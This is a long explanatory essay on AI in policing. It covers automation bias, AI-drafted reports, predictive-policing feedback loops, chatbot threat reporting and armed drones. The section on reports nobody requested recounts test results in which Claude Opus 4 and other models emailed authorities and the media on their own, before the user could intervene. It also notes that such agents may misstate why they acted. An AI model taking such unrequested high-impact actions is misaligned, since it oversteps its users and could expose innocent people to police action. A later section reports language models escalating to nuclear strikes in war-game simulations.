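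The cadets also switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, with 77% correct against the public's 52%. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between a West Point cadet and a student in Osaka or Lyon.

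Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure seems far too high because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. If the figure were accurate, it would show a serious fault, the opposite of accepting wrong advice.

In the closest test with police, "*Just like I thought*" (2023), Friso Selten and colleagues gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations agreed with the officers' professional intuition and others did not. The officers trusted and followed the advice mainly when it matched their intuition, and explaining the system's reasoning did not increase their trust.

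An experienced officer who follows only plausible advice will reject a software recommendation that seems absurd. This habit offers much less protection against facial recognition errors, because the wrong person the software returns looks like the right one. The officer will reject a candidate of the wrong age but accept a close lookalike. Correct advice will also do little to change an officer's mistaken belief, because it will seem implausible.

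Expertise alone does not remove the problem either. In 2012 Itiel Dror and colleagues slipped test searches into the normal work of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the true match appeared on the computer's list. The examiners made more false identifications among prints near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down.

The results conflict less when we consider what information the reviewers had besides the machine's answer. The cadets had given their own answer before seeing the machine's, and could check the shape of a wing against a guide. The Dutch officers could compare the advice with their years of experience. A detective comparing a blurry still with a stranger's licence photograph has no earlier opinion about who the culprit is, and can't settle the matter by looking more closely.

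In a randomised experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people annotated data with help from AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. A detective who rejects a face match may lose the only named suspect. Automation bias is therefore most likely where the reviewer sees the AI result first, lacks separate evidence, and must do more work to disagree. A facial recognition search can easily combine all three conditions, but police can change them by checking alibis and physical differences before anyone asks a witness.

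Robert Dillon sued over his arrest after facial recognition software flagged him as a possible match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to the complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, once they had the match, "the officers built a case to confirm it". The complaint also alleges that the investigating officer left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. If that is true, the officer did more than overlook the conflict between the match and the facts, and the judge had no chance to notice it.

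### A football match that never took place

Reviewers can accept false text for much the same reasons. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. It relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose case mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

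The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI for this work and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself and apologised. The false result had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that writes answers in ordinary prose. Checking any list of West Ham's results would have exposed the error within a minute, but the officers who prepared the case did not catch it, and the claim was included in the material put before the group.

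Britain's chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, reviewed the affair and found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. His finding fits the Dutch experiment well. A claim about trouble-prone visitors at an earlier English match would have seemed plausible to officers who expected trouble. If Copilot had invented a match that made the supporters look harmless, somebody might have checked it.

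Copilot's error was only one of the problems with the decision. Cooke also criticised how the force had presented the real disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, and the force's case would have been weak even without the nonexistent match. The error did further damage because senior officers did not know where the claim had come from and gave Parliament a wrong explanation of it. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days.

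### When the draft becomes the officer's account

An officer who reviews an AI-drafted report has an advantage over a detective who reviews a face match, because the officer was at the scene. Draft One, a program from the body camera maker Axon, transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to write a narrative from the transcript. The officer then edits and signs the narrative. Officers can still miss errors less obvious than the frog in Heber City's report.

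In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI for the time being. They described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The sentence was grammatical and believable, so a reader could catch the error only by remembering who had been there.

An officer's memory may not stay independent of the draft for long, either. Psychologists have known since Elizabeth Loftus's experiments in the 1970s that people who read a false detail about an event they witnessed often come to remember it as true. Similarly, an officer who isn't sure whether a suspect pulled away before or after an order may read one version in the draft and later testify to it sincerely. It would be safer for officers to record what they remember before they see the draft, as the West Point cadets did with their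 aircraft. That takes time, and saving time is the main reason to buy the software. However, *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues, found that an AI drafting tool did not make officers faster at writing reports.

The danger is greater when software has little record of the event it describes. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago, Sara Ellis, described body camera footage of an immigration agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, then having it write a report. Ellis wrote that this practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports on the use of force did not match the video. A language model given so little information will fill the gaps with what usually happens in such reports, which in a report on force may include resistance by the suspect.

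Anyone investigating such an error needs to know which words the software wrote and which the officer did. EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had copied the text into the final report. Without the draft, a defence lawyer who finds a false statement can't tell whether the officer wrote it or failed to remove it, and a police force can't count how many AI errors its officers miss. Some states have begun to require forces to save the draft.

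## How crime predictions can confirm themselves

A crime forecast can mislead a police force even when all the records it uses are accurate, because those records depend on where police looked for crime as well as where it happened.

### From record to map and back

When a crime forecast sends officers to a district, they record the crimes they come across there, and those records go into the next forecast. A district that had extra patrols last month will therefore tend to appear to have more crime this month, even if its residents commit no more crime than people elsewhere.

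The strength of this loop depends on how police learn of the crime. A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol car passed the house that day, so extra patrols add few burglary records. But police find cannabis possession by stopping and searching people, so those records depend directly on where the software sends officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler et al., 2017) calls the first kind of record a reported incident and the second a discovered incident.

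The public reports most of the crime that police know about. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share from victims and witnesses at about 80% and the share from police at the scene at about 6%. These figures suggest that burglary forecasts have a low risk of confirming themselves, but they are averages across all crimes and may not hold for drug possession.

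PredPol, for years the best-known forecasting program in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in an area at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to the comparison with earthquakes: seismographs are everywhere and will register a tremor wherever it occurs, but patrols are not everywhere.

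### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer finds crime at its true rate wherever he goes.

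Suppose the districts have the same amount of crime, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and every visit uncovers a crime. One possible run goes like this.

| Day | Officer goes to | Balls for A and B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 and 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 and 2 | 67% |
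| 5 | A | 5 and 2 | 71% |

As the urn fills, each new ball changes A's share less, and the share settles at a level largely decided by luck in the first few days. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every final share is equally likely, so in half of all runs one of two identical districts ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

A longer history makes the outcome vary less, but it doesn't make it fairer. If police start with 30 records from A and 10 from B only because they used to patrol A more, A's final share will usually be between 60% and 90%. The officer's later findings don't tend to move that share back towards 50%.

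If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, police who matched patrols to crime would send about 52% of their patrols to B. But Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share will approach 100%.

The proof concerns the very long run, though. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and keeps them all, B would typically need well over 100,000 patrols to reach even 60%. B's share can change much faster if the software drops old records. The next table leaves out chance variation and shows a force that divides 1,000 patrols a month in proportion to the previous month's discoveries.

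| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

In month 2 the patrols match the crime rates almost exactly. But when the force counts discoveries again, B's lead reflects both its extra patrols and its slightly higher crime. The ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by a factor of 1.1 each month.

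Reported crimes weaken this effect because they come in from a district whether or not officers patrol it. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54% of the patrols instead of 52%, an error few police chiefs would notice. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, B gets 62%. The error also grows with the real difference in crime between the districts. If B has three times as much crime as A and the weights are equal, B gets 82% of the patrols instead of 75%.

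The researchers also ran PredPol's published algorithm on data from Oakland, California, in 300 simulations of one year each. The patrol shares it assigned varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right values. Real forecasting software may therefore err more erratically than the urn model, which moves steadily toward the wrong shares.

### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discoveries, but not reported crimes, from places that police visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the force randomly discards 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in the other district before updating the software. Applied to month 13 above, this keeps about 20 of B's 83 discoveries and about 18 of A's 24. That is close to the true ratio of 11 to 10, so the next month's patrols go back to roughly 524 in B and 476 in A.

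A police force could do this without seeing the vendor's code, since only the input data changes. It would need reliable logs of where patrols went, and records that separate what officers discovered from what the public reported. It would also have to keep patrolling both districts. By month 49, district A gets ten patrols a month, and there is about a one-in-three chance that they find nothing.

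Visits to the two districts must also be alike, which is a harder condition to meet. If officers patrol B on foot and search young men but only drive through A, adjusting for the number of visits will not remove the bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when the crimes officers discover don't reflect the true crime rate, and there is plenty of reason to think they often don't.

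The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers in B should find less crime as their numbers rise, which would slow the loop and might reverse it.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the same algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By that estimate, drug use was roughly equal across racial groups and spread fairly evenly over the city. But drug arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest.

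The algorithm did not correct the imbalance. Had police followed its forecasts on every day of 2011, Black residents would have come under targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Lopsided records were enough to produce this result without feedback. To study feedback, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm would have sent patrols, and fed the additions into later forecasts. The algorithm then placed a growing share of the city's predicted crime in the areas it had already picked. The 20% was an assumption, because nobody had measured how many more drug crimes Oakland's officers would have found.

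PredPol did not sell forecasts of drug crime, and The Markup (2021), an American news site, points out that the study used no predictions that police had acted on. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation. She had chosen drug crime because police records of it can be compared with health surveys, and she expected uneven records of other crimes to cause the same problem. Her answer is fair, but the size of the effect in Oakland does not apply to burglary, because patrols have much less influence on which burglaries are recorded.

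In a field experiment in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three police divisions received a daily map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to visit when they had time. On some days the algorithm chose the boxes, and on others a crime analyst did. The map was selected at random, and the officers were not told which kind they had.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on 249 days when police used an algorithm's maps with arrests on 261 days when they used analysts' maps. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the areas marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Brantingham and Mohler had founded PredPol,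 which is a good reason to repeat the study independently, but the random assignment of maps makes its findings harder to dismiss.

These findings are compatible, partly because the studies covered different crimes. The Los Angeles algorithm worked from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which police mostly learn about when a victim calls. Arrests were not fed back into it. Brantingham and colleagues warn that for arrests or offences policed at officers' discretion, "pessimism may be warranted", which is close to what Lum and Isaac had argued.

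Lum and Isaac compared the forecasts with an estimate of actual drug use, while the Los Angeles trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, who had access to the same crime records. If those records exaggerated crime in a Latino neighbourhood, both maps could send officers there too often, and the arrests would look alike. The trial also switched between the maps from day to day, so an analyst could use what officers had recorded on an algorithm day the next morning. This makes a slow feedback loop almost impossible to detect. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm's maps did not make arrests noticeably more skewed than the analysts' maps did, but very weak evidence about the effects of years of forecasting.

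Relying on crime reports from the public can also bias predictions. Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, where victims in some districts are much less likely than others to go to the police. Forecasts based only on victims' reports placed too few hotspots in those districts, whatever their real level of crime. Those districts would have got fewer patrols as a result. If that discouraged residents from reporting later crimes, the feedback loop would lead to too little policing instead of too much.

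### The same loop on a paper map

A police chief who gives up forecasting software will probably go back to hot spot policing, which sends patrols to places with many recent crimes and has the same weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Baltimore's crime records. Its eight scenarios each ran for 300 simulated days and differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

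Patrols became more concentrated over time under both approaches. Averaged over the simulation, PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of the eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. But the researchers say it amplified bias faster and so could do worse over a longer period. Their detailed results are more mixed. On one measure of racial bias, a simple hot spot map based on the past month changed fastest in five scenarios.

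In some scenarios the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance exists in the records and the city's geography, so a police force can't assume that another city's results apply to its own. Semsar and colleagues recommend that police simulate a system on local data before deploying it, which Baltimore's police had not done.

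### Why nobody vetoes it

A forecasting loop has no single moment when someone clearly should have intervened, unlike a false gun alert, where someone can identify the minute when a stand-down message should have gone out. In month 13 of the table, a supervisor sees that officers found 83 crimes in B and 24 in A, and decides to send a few more patrols to B. Given those figures, her decision is sensible, as were the twelve before it. If she rejected one day's map, the next day's would still be based on the same records.

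A self-confirming crime prediction counts as an operational loss of control because the people in charge cannot understand or reverse the process before it harms someone. The harm is extra stops, searches and arrests in one district, or burglaries that go unattended in another, and correcting the software later does not undo it. Requiring a person to approve each prediction map would add little protection, since a reviewer with the same records as the software would have no grounds to reject it.

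The loop also keeps police from collecting the evidence that would expose it. By month 49 they have almost no recent information about A, and the single crime recorded there seems to justify their absence. Lum and Isaac are also concerned about responsibility, because a chief who once had to defend a patrol plan can now refer critics to software that appears scientific and that few people understand.

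### How to detect it

The most direct check is to divide the number of crimes discovered by the number of patrols. In the table, B's total rises from 55 crimes to 109 while the rate per patrol stays at 11%, so a supervisor checking the rate would see that crime had not changed. The check works only if the force keeps patrol logs and officers search equally hard everywhere.

Sending a small share of patrols to places chosen at random would do more. As Ensign and colleagues note, an officer whose destination does not depend on where crime was found before will eventually learn how crime is truly divided between two districts. A force could reserve perhaps one patrol in twenty for this and compare the results with the forecast. Officers would spend some time in quiet streets, and the force would have to make sure that they did not treat these patrols as a break.

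Data from outside the police provide another check. Health surveys served this purpose in Oakland, and hospital records of assaults could do the same for violence. Where no outside source exists, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing a district's reporting profile with those of similar districts. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but the paper cautions that it does not measure missing crime. If police neglect a whole group of similar districts, none of them will stand out.

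Auditors can also simulate the feedback loop before police buy the software. *FairSense* (2025) presents a method for testing how the fairness of a machine learning system changes over time, and includes predictive policing as one of its cases. Another option is to use data that the loop barely affects. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which researchers chose to forecast serious violence, partly because reports of it depend less on whether police are nearby.

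### What police predict now

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing two months later. The company renamed itself Geolitica. In autumn 2023, The Markup found that fewer than one in 200 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, had matched a reported crime. The company closed at the end of that year, when SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, took over its engineers, patents and customers.

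Police have continued to use crime forecasting since the company closed. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, describes it as one of the main policing strategies in the United States and among the most disputed. In early 2025, Amnesty International counted 32 police forces in Britain that had used software to predict where crime would happen. The British government wants a national real-time crime map by 2030.

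Some of the newer proposals concern offences that police often discover for themselves. In *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Appel (2026) proposes predictive models for illegal street vending, nightlife disorder and homeless encampments. Complaints from residents would supply part of the data and weaken the feedback loop, but tickets that officers write to street vendors would strengthen it, because the number of tickets depends heavily on how many officers go looking.

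Police have also predicted which people will be involved in crime. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing crimes. A program that used arrest data had put him on a list of about 400 people. RAND researchers evaluated an early version of the list and found that people on it were no more likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. Officers may have used the list to find suspects, and each resulting arrest could then have raised the program's score for that person. The European Union now bans some predictions about which people will be involved in crime.

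In the United States, the latest predictions are about drivers. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page recounted a finding by the website 404 Media that Border Patrol units were analysing people's financial activity and other data to choose vehicles for local police to stop. A month later, the ACLU described software that flags "suspicious" journeys from number plate records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*, officers may then look for a minor traffic violation to justify stopping the driver, and in some cases have concealed the real reason.

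The public almost never reports drugs or cash hidden in a car. If such a system learned from the results of its own stops, it would therefore be close to the urn model with no reported crimes. Police would find contraband on the routes they already considered suspicious and would know very little about what was carried on the others. The correction would also be hard to apply, because an officer who writes down a broken tail light as the reason for a stop leaves no record that the software prompted it.

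## Software agents, drones and robots that act with less human involvement

After a gun alert, face match or crime forecast, a person decides what to do next. A software agent, drone or robot can take the next step itself by contacting the police, flying to the scene or using force. The danger depends on what the machine does and whether anyone can still reverse it.

### Asking a model whether to call the police

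A doorbell camera that called the police by itself would be fairly easy to build, because ordinary language models can now interpret pictures. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested whether three models of the time would recommend calling the police. Calacci told MIT News that people connecting such models to cameras and police was a "real, imminent, practical threat".

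The researchers used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras shared on a neighbourhood app in 2019. Each showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators labelled about 39% of the videos as showing a theft or break-in. In the rest, the person waited at the door, left, or talked to the resident. The researchers gave each model up to ten frames from each video and asked whether a crime was happening. They separately asked whether to call the police, and asked each question three times.

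| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended calling the police | 20% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Recommended it when the video showed no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

When asked whether to call the police, GPT-4 refused to answer about 80% of the time, and its figures exclude those refusals. In one video, a visitor waited at a front door. GPT-4 answered that there was no crime because the person was "simply standing near the door". But when asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so because the person was "suspiciously lingering".

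The two answers need not conflict, since a resident might sensibly report a stranger who is trying car doors but has not yet stolen anything. That cannot explain Claude's results in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. There, Claude recommended calling the police for about 45% of the videos that showed a crime and about 45% of those that did not, so its recommendation gave little or no information about whether a video showed a crime.

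After adjusting for the activity, the time of day and the person's appearance, the researchers found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police in whiter neighbourhoods. The models were not told where the homes were, so they must have responded to something in the videos. The unadjusted rates are less clear. Gemini recommended the police for real crimes more often in mostly white neighbourhoods (64.7% against 51.8%), and no model's rate for harmless videos differed significantly between neighbourhoods. Dark skin did not make any model more likely to recommend the police. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had worked hard to reduce skin-tone bias because it was widely expected. If so, testing for an expected bias can miss a different one.

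Claude and GPT-4 also gave different answers (yes, no or ambiguous) for 77% of the videos, so whether police were sent to a delivery driver could depend on which model the camera maker had licensed. However, the models would probably have flagged fewer visitors in ordinary doorbell footage, because people tend to post videos that worried them.

All three models are now obsolete. Newer ones are better at describing what happens in police footage but are still unreliable. According to Princeton Engineering, Princeton researchers asked 12 models whether officers in public police videos ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The best were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips, and the worst 11%.

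Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four video systems on 27 British body camera recordings. The system that did best overall attributed 27.7% of spoken lines to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. If these unsupported events occurred independently, a report listing five events would have about an even chance of including at least one. Most of the recordings showed dramatic incidents and were released through news outlets, so routine footage could be easier to describe. But the tests only covered describing events, which is easier than deciding whether they justify a police response.

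AI could also be used in control rooms to prioritize emergency calls. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven models the text of emergency calls and required each to answer with a one-word priority level. The instructions sensibly told the models to consider only the incident itself. But a one-word answer conveys even less of a caller's doubt than the list of incident types did in Henry Louis Gates's case, and Gillooly's Michigan study suggests that the rating would influence officers at the scene.

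### Reports that nobody requested

A software agent with an email account can send a report itself instead of only recommending one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described this in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025.

In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company. It had standing instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against normal procedures. While answering a simulated user's loosely related question, the model came across evidence that managers planned to hide deaths in a clinical trial. It emailed two American government agencies, copying in a third and a news organisation, all in one turn, before the user could intervene.

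The instructions had clearly encouraged the model, but Anthropic saw similar, less extreme behaviour with subtler instructions. In 414 test conversations, an automated classifier counted 58 in which Claude Opus 4 took a surprising, high-impact action without a direct request. The counts for three other Claude models were between 36 and 45. The conversations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in an office.

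Some other developers' models also report wrongdoing. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes SnitchBench, a public test that counts a model's attempts to contact government agencies or the media but not its emails inside the company. In another simulated workplace, *Why Did My Model Do That?* found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 reported wrongdoing at a substantial rate, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. Removing the ethically troubling material changed the behaviour more than any other edit, although the model cited another motive more often. An investigator who asks such an agent why it called the police may therefore get a misleading answer, much as Taylor did when officers did not mention the dispatcher's warning.

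Anthropic calls this whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle", and many people would admire an employee who exposed hidden deaths. But Anthropic worries that an agent may act on incomplete or misleading information, which could happen very easily in policing. An agent that reads a company's messages might find a manager's joke about shooting a colleague and send it to the police without the surrounding jokes. Someone could also plant a false document for the agent to find, which would be a form of swatting in which the perpetrator never has to speak to the police.

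Nobody has shown that an agent's email to the police has led to an armed response. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up on other misconduct by agents, including secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud, also stresses that all of its cases come from simulations. Even so, an email reaches the police as soon as an agent sends it, and the company can correct it only after somebody there finds out. If the agent needs a person's approval for any message to an outside address, a mistaken accusation stays inside the company at least until that person has read it.

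### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

An AI company can also make the opposite mistake and fail to report someone dangerous. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT as a possible warning of violence. Employees reviewed them and blocked the account, but decided not to contact the police.

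OpenAI blocked the shooter's account in June 2025, nearly eight months before the attack. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, staff had not found "credible or imminent planning", which the company then required for a police referral. Software had flagged the account and staff had plenty of time to act, but they applied a rule that turned out to be too strict. Blocking the account also made it harder to monitor someone whose messages had worried reviewers. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had opened a second account.

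In a letter to Canadian ministers later that month, OpenAI said that it had some months earlier loosened its rule for reporting users, who no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would report them. It said that it would have reported the account under the new rule. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan".

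The new rule would have caught this user, but that is not very reassuring because OpenAI was checking it against a case whose outcome it knew. It would help to know how many harmless users the same rule reports. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects that number to rise. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he compares such reporting to automatic searches for child abuse images, which have wrongly implicated parents who photographed their children in the bath. He says a system has to draw a line somewhere between role-play, fantasy and serious intent, and will sometimes draw it wrongly.

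Suppose a company has 100 million users, ten of whom will attempt a serious attack this year. Police have time to investigate 1,000 referrals and, if they receive more, pick which ones to investigate at random.

| What a user must write before the company reports them | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Dangerous users investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target, a means and a time | 2 | 100 | 2 |
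| Something that suggests a real risk | 6 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Any talk of violence | 9 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The middle rule brings one more dangerous person to investigators' attention than the strict rule, but police also investigate about 900 more harmless people. The loosest rule flags nearly every dangerous user, but it is the worst of the three because police almost never get to them. Real police would prioritize referrals instead of choosing them at random, which would help. But prioritizing depends on details such as a target or a date, and a looser rule lets through more referrals without them.

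Each investigation also carries some risk. Officers who visit a lonely teenager after a report of planned violence arrive expecting danger. People who know that a chatbot may report them could stop telling it about violent thoughts, including some who would have hurt nobody and might have taken its advice to get help.

Most of the legal pressure on OpenAI pushes it toward reporting users to the police. British Columbia is suing it in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province also wants federal criminal law changed to make sure someone is accountable for AI. If a company can lose a lawsuit over a threat it missed but faces no penalty for reporting a harmless person, it has an incentive to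 report too much, as ShotSpotter's maker had under its New York contract.

AI companies can also refuse dangerous requests, whether or not they report the user. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relays an allegation from November 2026 that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If this is true, the model should have refused. An unnecessary refusal annoys a hobbyist but does far less harm than sending police to their home, so a company can reasonably set a much lower threshold for refusing than for reporting.

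### Language models in simulated wars

No police force is known to let a language model decide when to use force, so the closest experiments simulate international conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of the same model led eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear attacks. All five models tested escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

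GPT-4 with safety training never used nuclear weapons, while a version without it chose them for about 7% of its actions.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it would do, then chose its actual move without seeing the opponent's choice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for battlefield use) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The options included eight kinds of concession, from minimal to surrender, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns.

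GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

These results are not enough to conclude that language models are too aggressive to advise police on force. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, and a leader who gave ground was losing, but an officer who steps back from a confused man with a knife and waits for a colleague has not lost anything. The other player in the games was also a language model, whereas officers face people who may be drunk, ill or terrified. Rivera and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that models behave like human decision-makers, and *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests models on 136 military scenarios,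 says that simplified scenarios limit how far its findings apply to real combat.

The behaviour is also easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words asking it to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted, and its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its word choice less random cut the score by almost as much. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature.

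The study's result can equally support the opposite conclusion. If a short instruction can more than halve a model's aggression, a supplier who rewrites the instructions for an unrelated reason could double it again, and the police force using the product might not know. The study also covered only one model and did not check whether the countries still achieved their aims.

The war games are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. Before a model advises officers, testers should give it police scenarios in which the right answer is to wait, withdraw or do nothing, and count how often it picks that answer. They should then repeat the scenarios with a deadline.

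### Robots and drones that can use force

On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover inside a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb disposal robot, drove the robot to the other side of a wall from him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was probably the first time that American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

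Officers steered the robot by remote control, chose the spot for the explosion and triggered it. The killing involved no AI, but it raised a question about the use of force at a distance.

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force if lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. Only a few senior commanders could approve such use. Police said they did not plan to fit robots with guns but might use explosives. After public protest, the board reversed the decision a week later.

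Axon makes body cameras and the Taser, a weapon that fires electrified darts. In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced plans for a small Taser-armed drone that schools could install. Axon said that a person would make every decision to fire. Its AI ethics board had recently voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of such drones. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The departing members doubted that a drone would do much against a mass shooter and feared that police would come to use it in far less serious cases.

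Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, offers schools small drones that remote pilots would fly at a gunman, ramming him or firing pepper projectiles. In 2025 Florida set aside money for a trial of such drones.

Most police drones carry only cameras. Since 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, have launched drones from rooftops to respond to emergency calls. The drones often arrive before any officer, and many American forces have copied the practice. New York's police have also used drones to respond to ShotSpotter alerts.

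| System | What the machine does by itself | What a person decides | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
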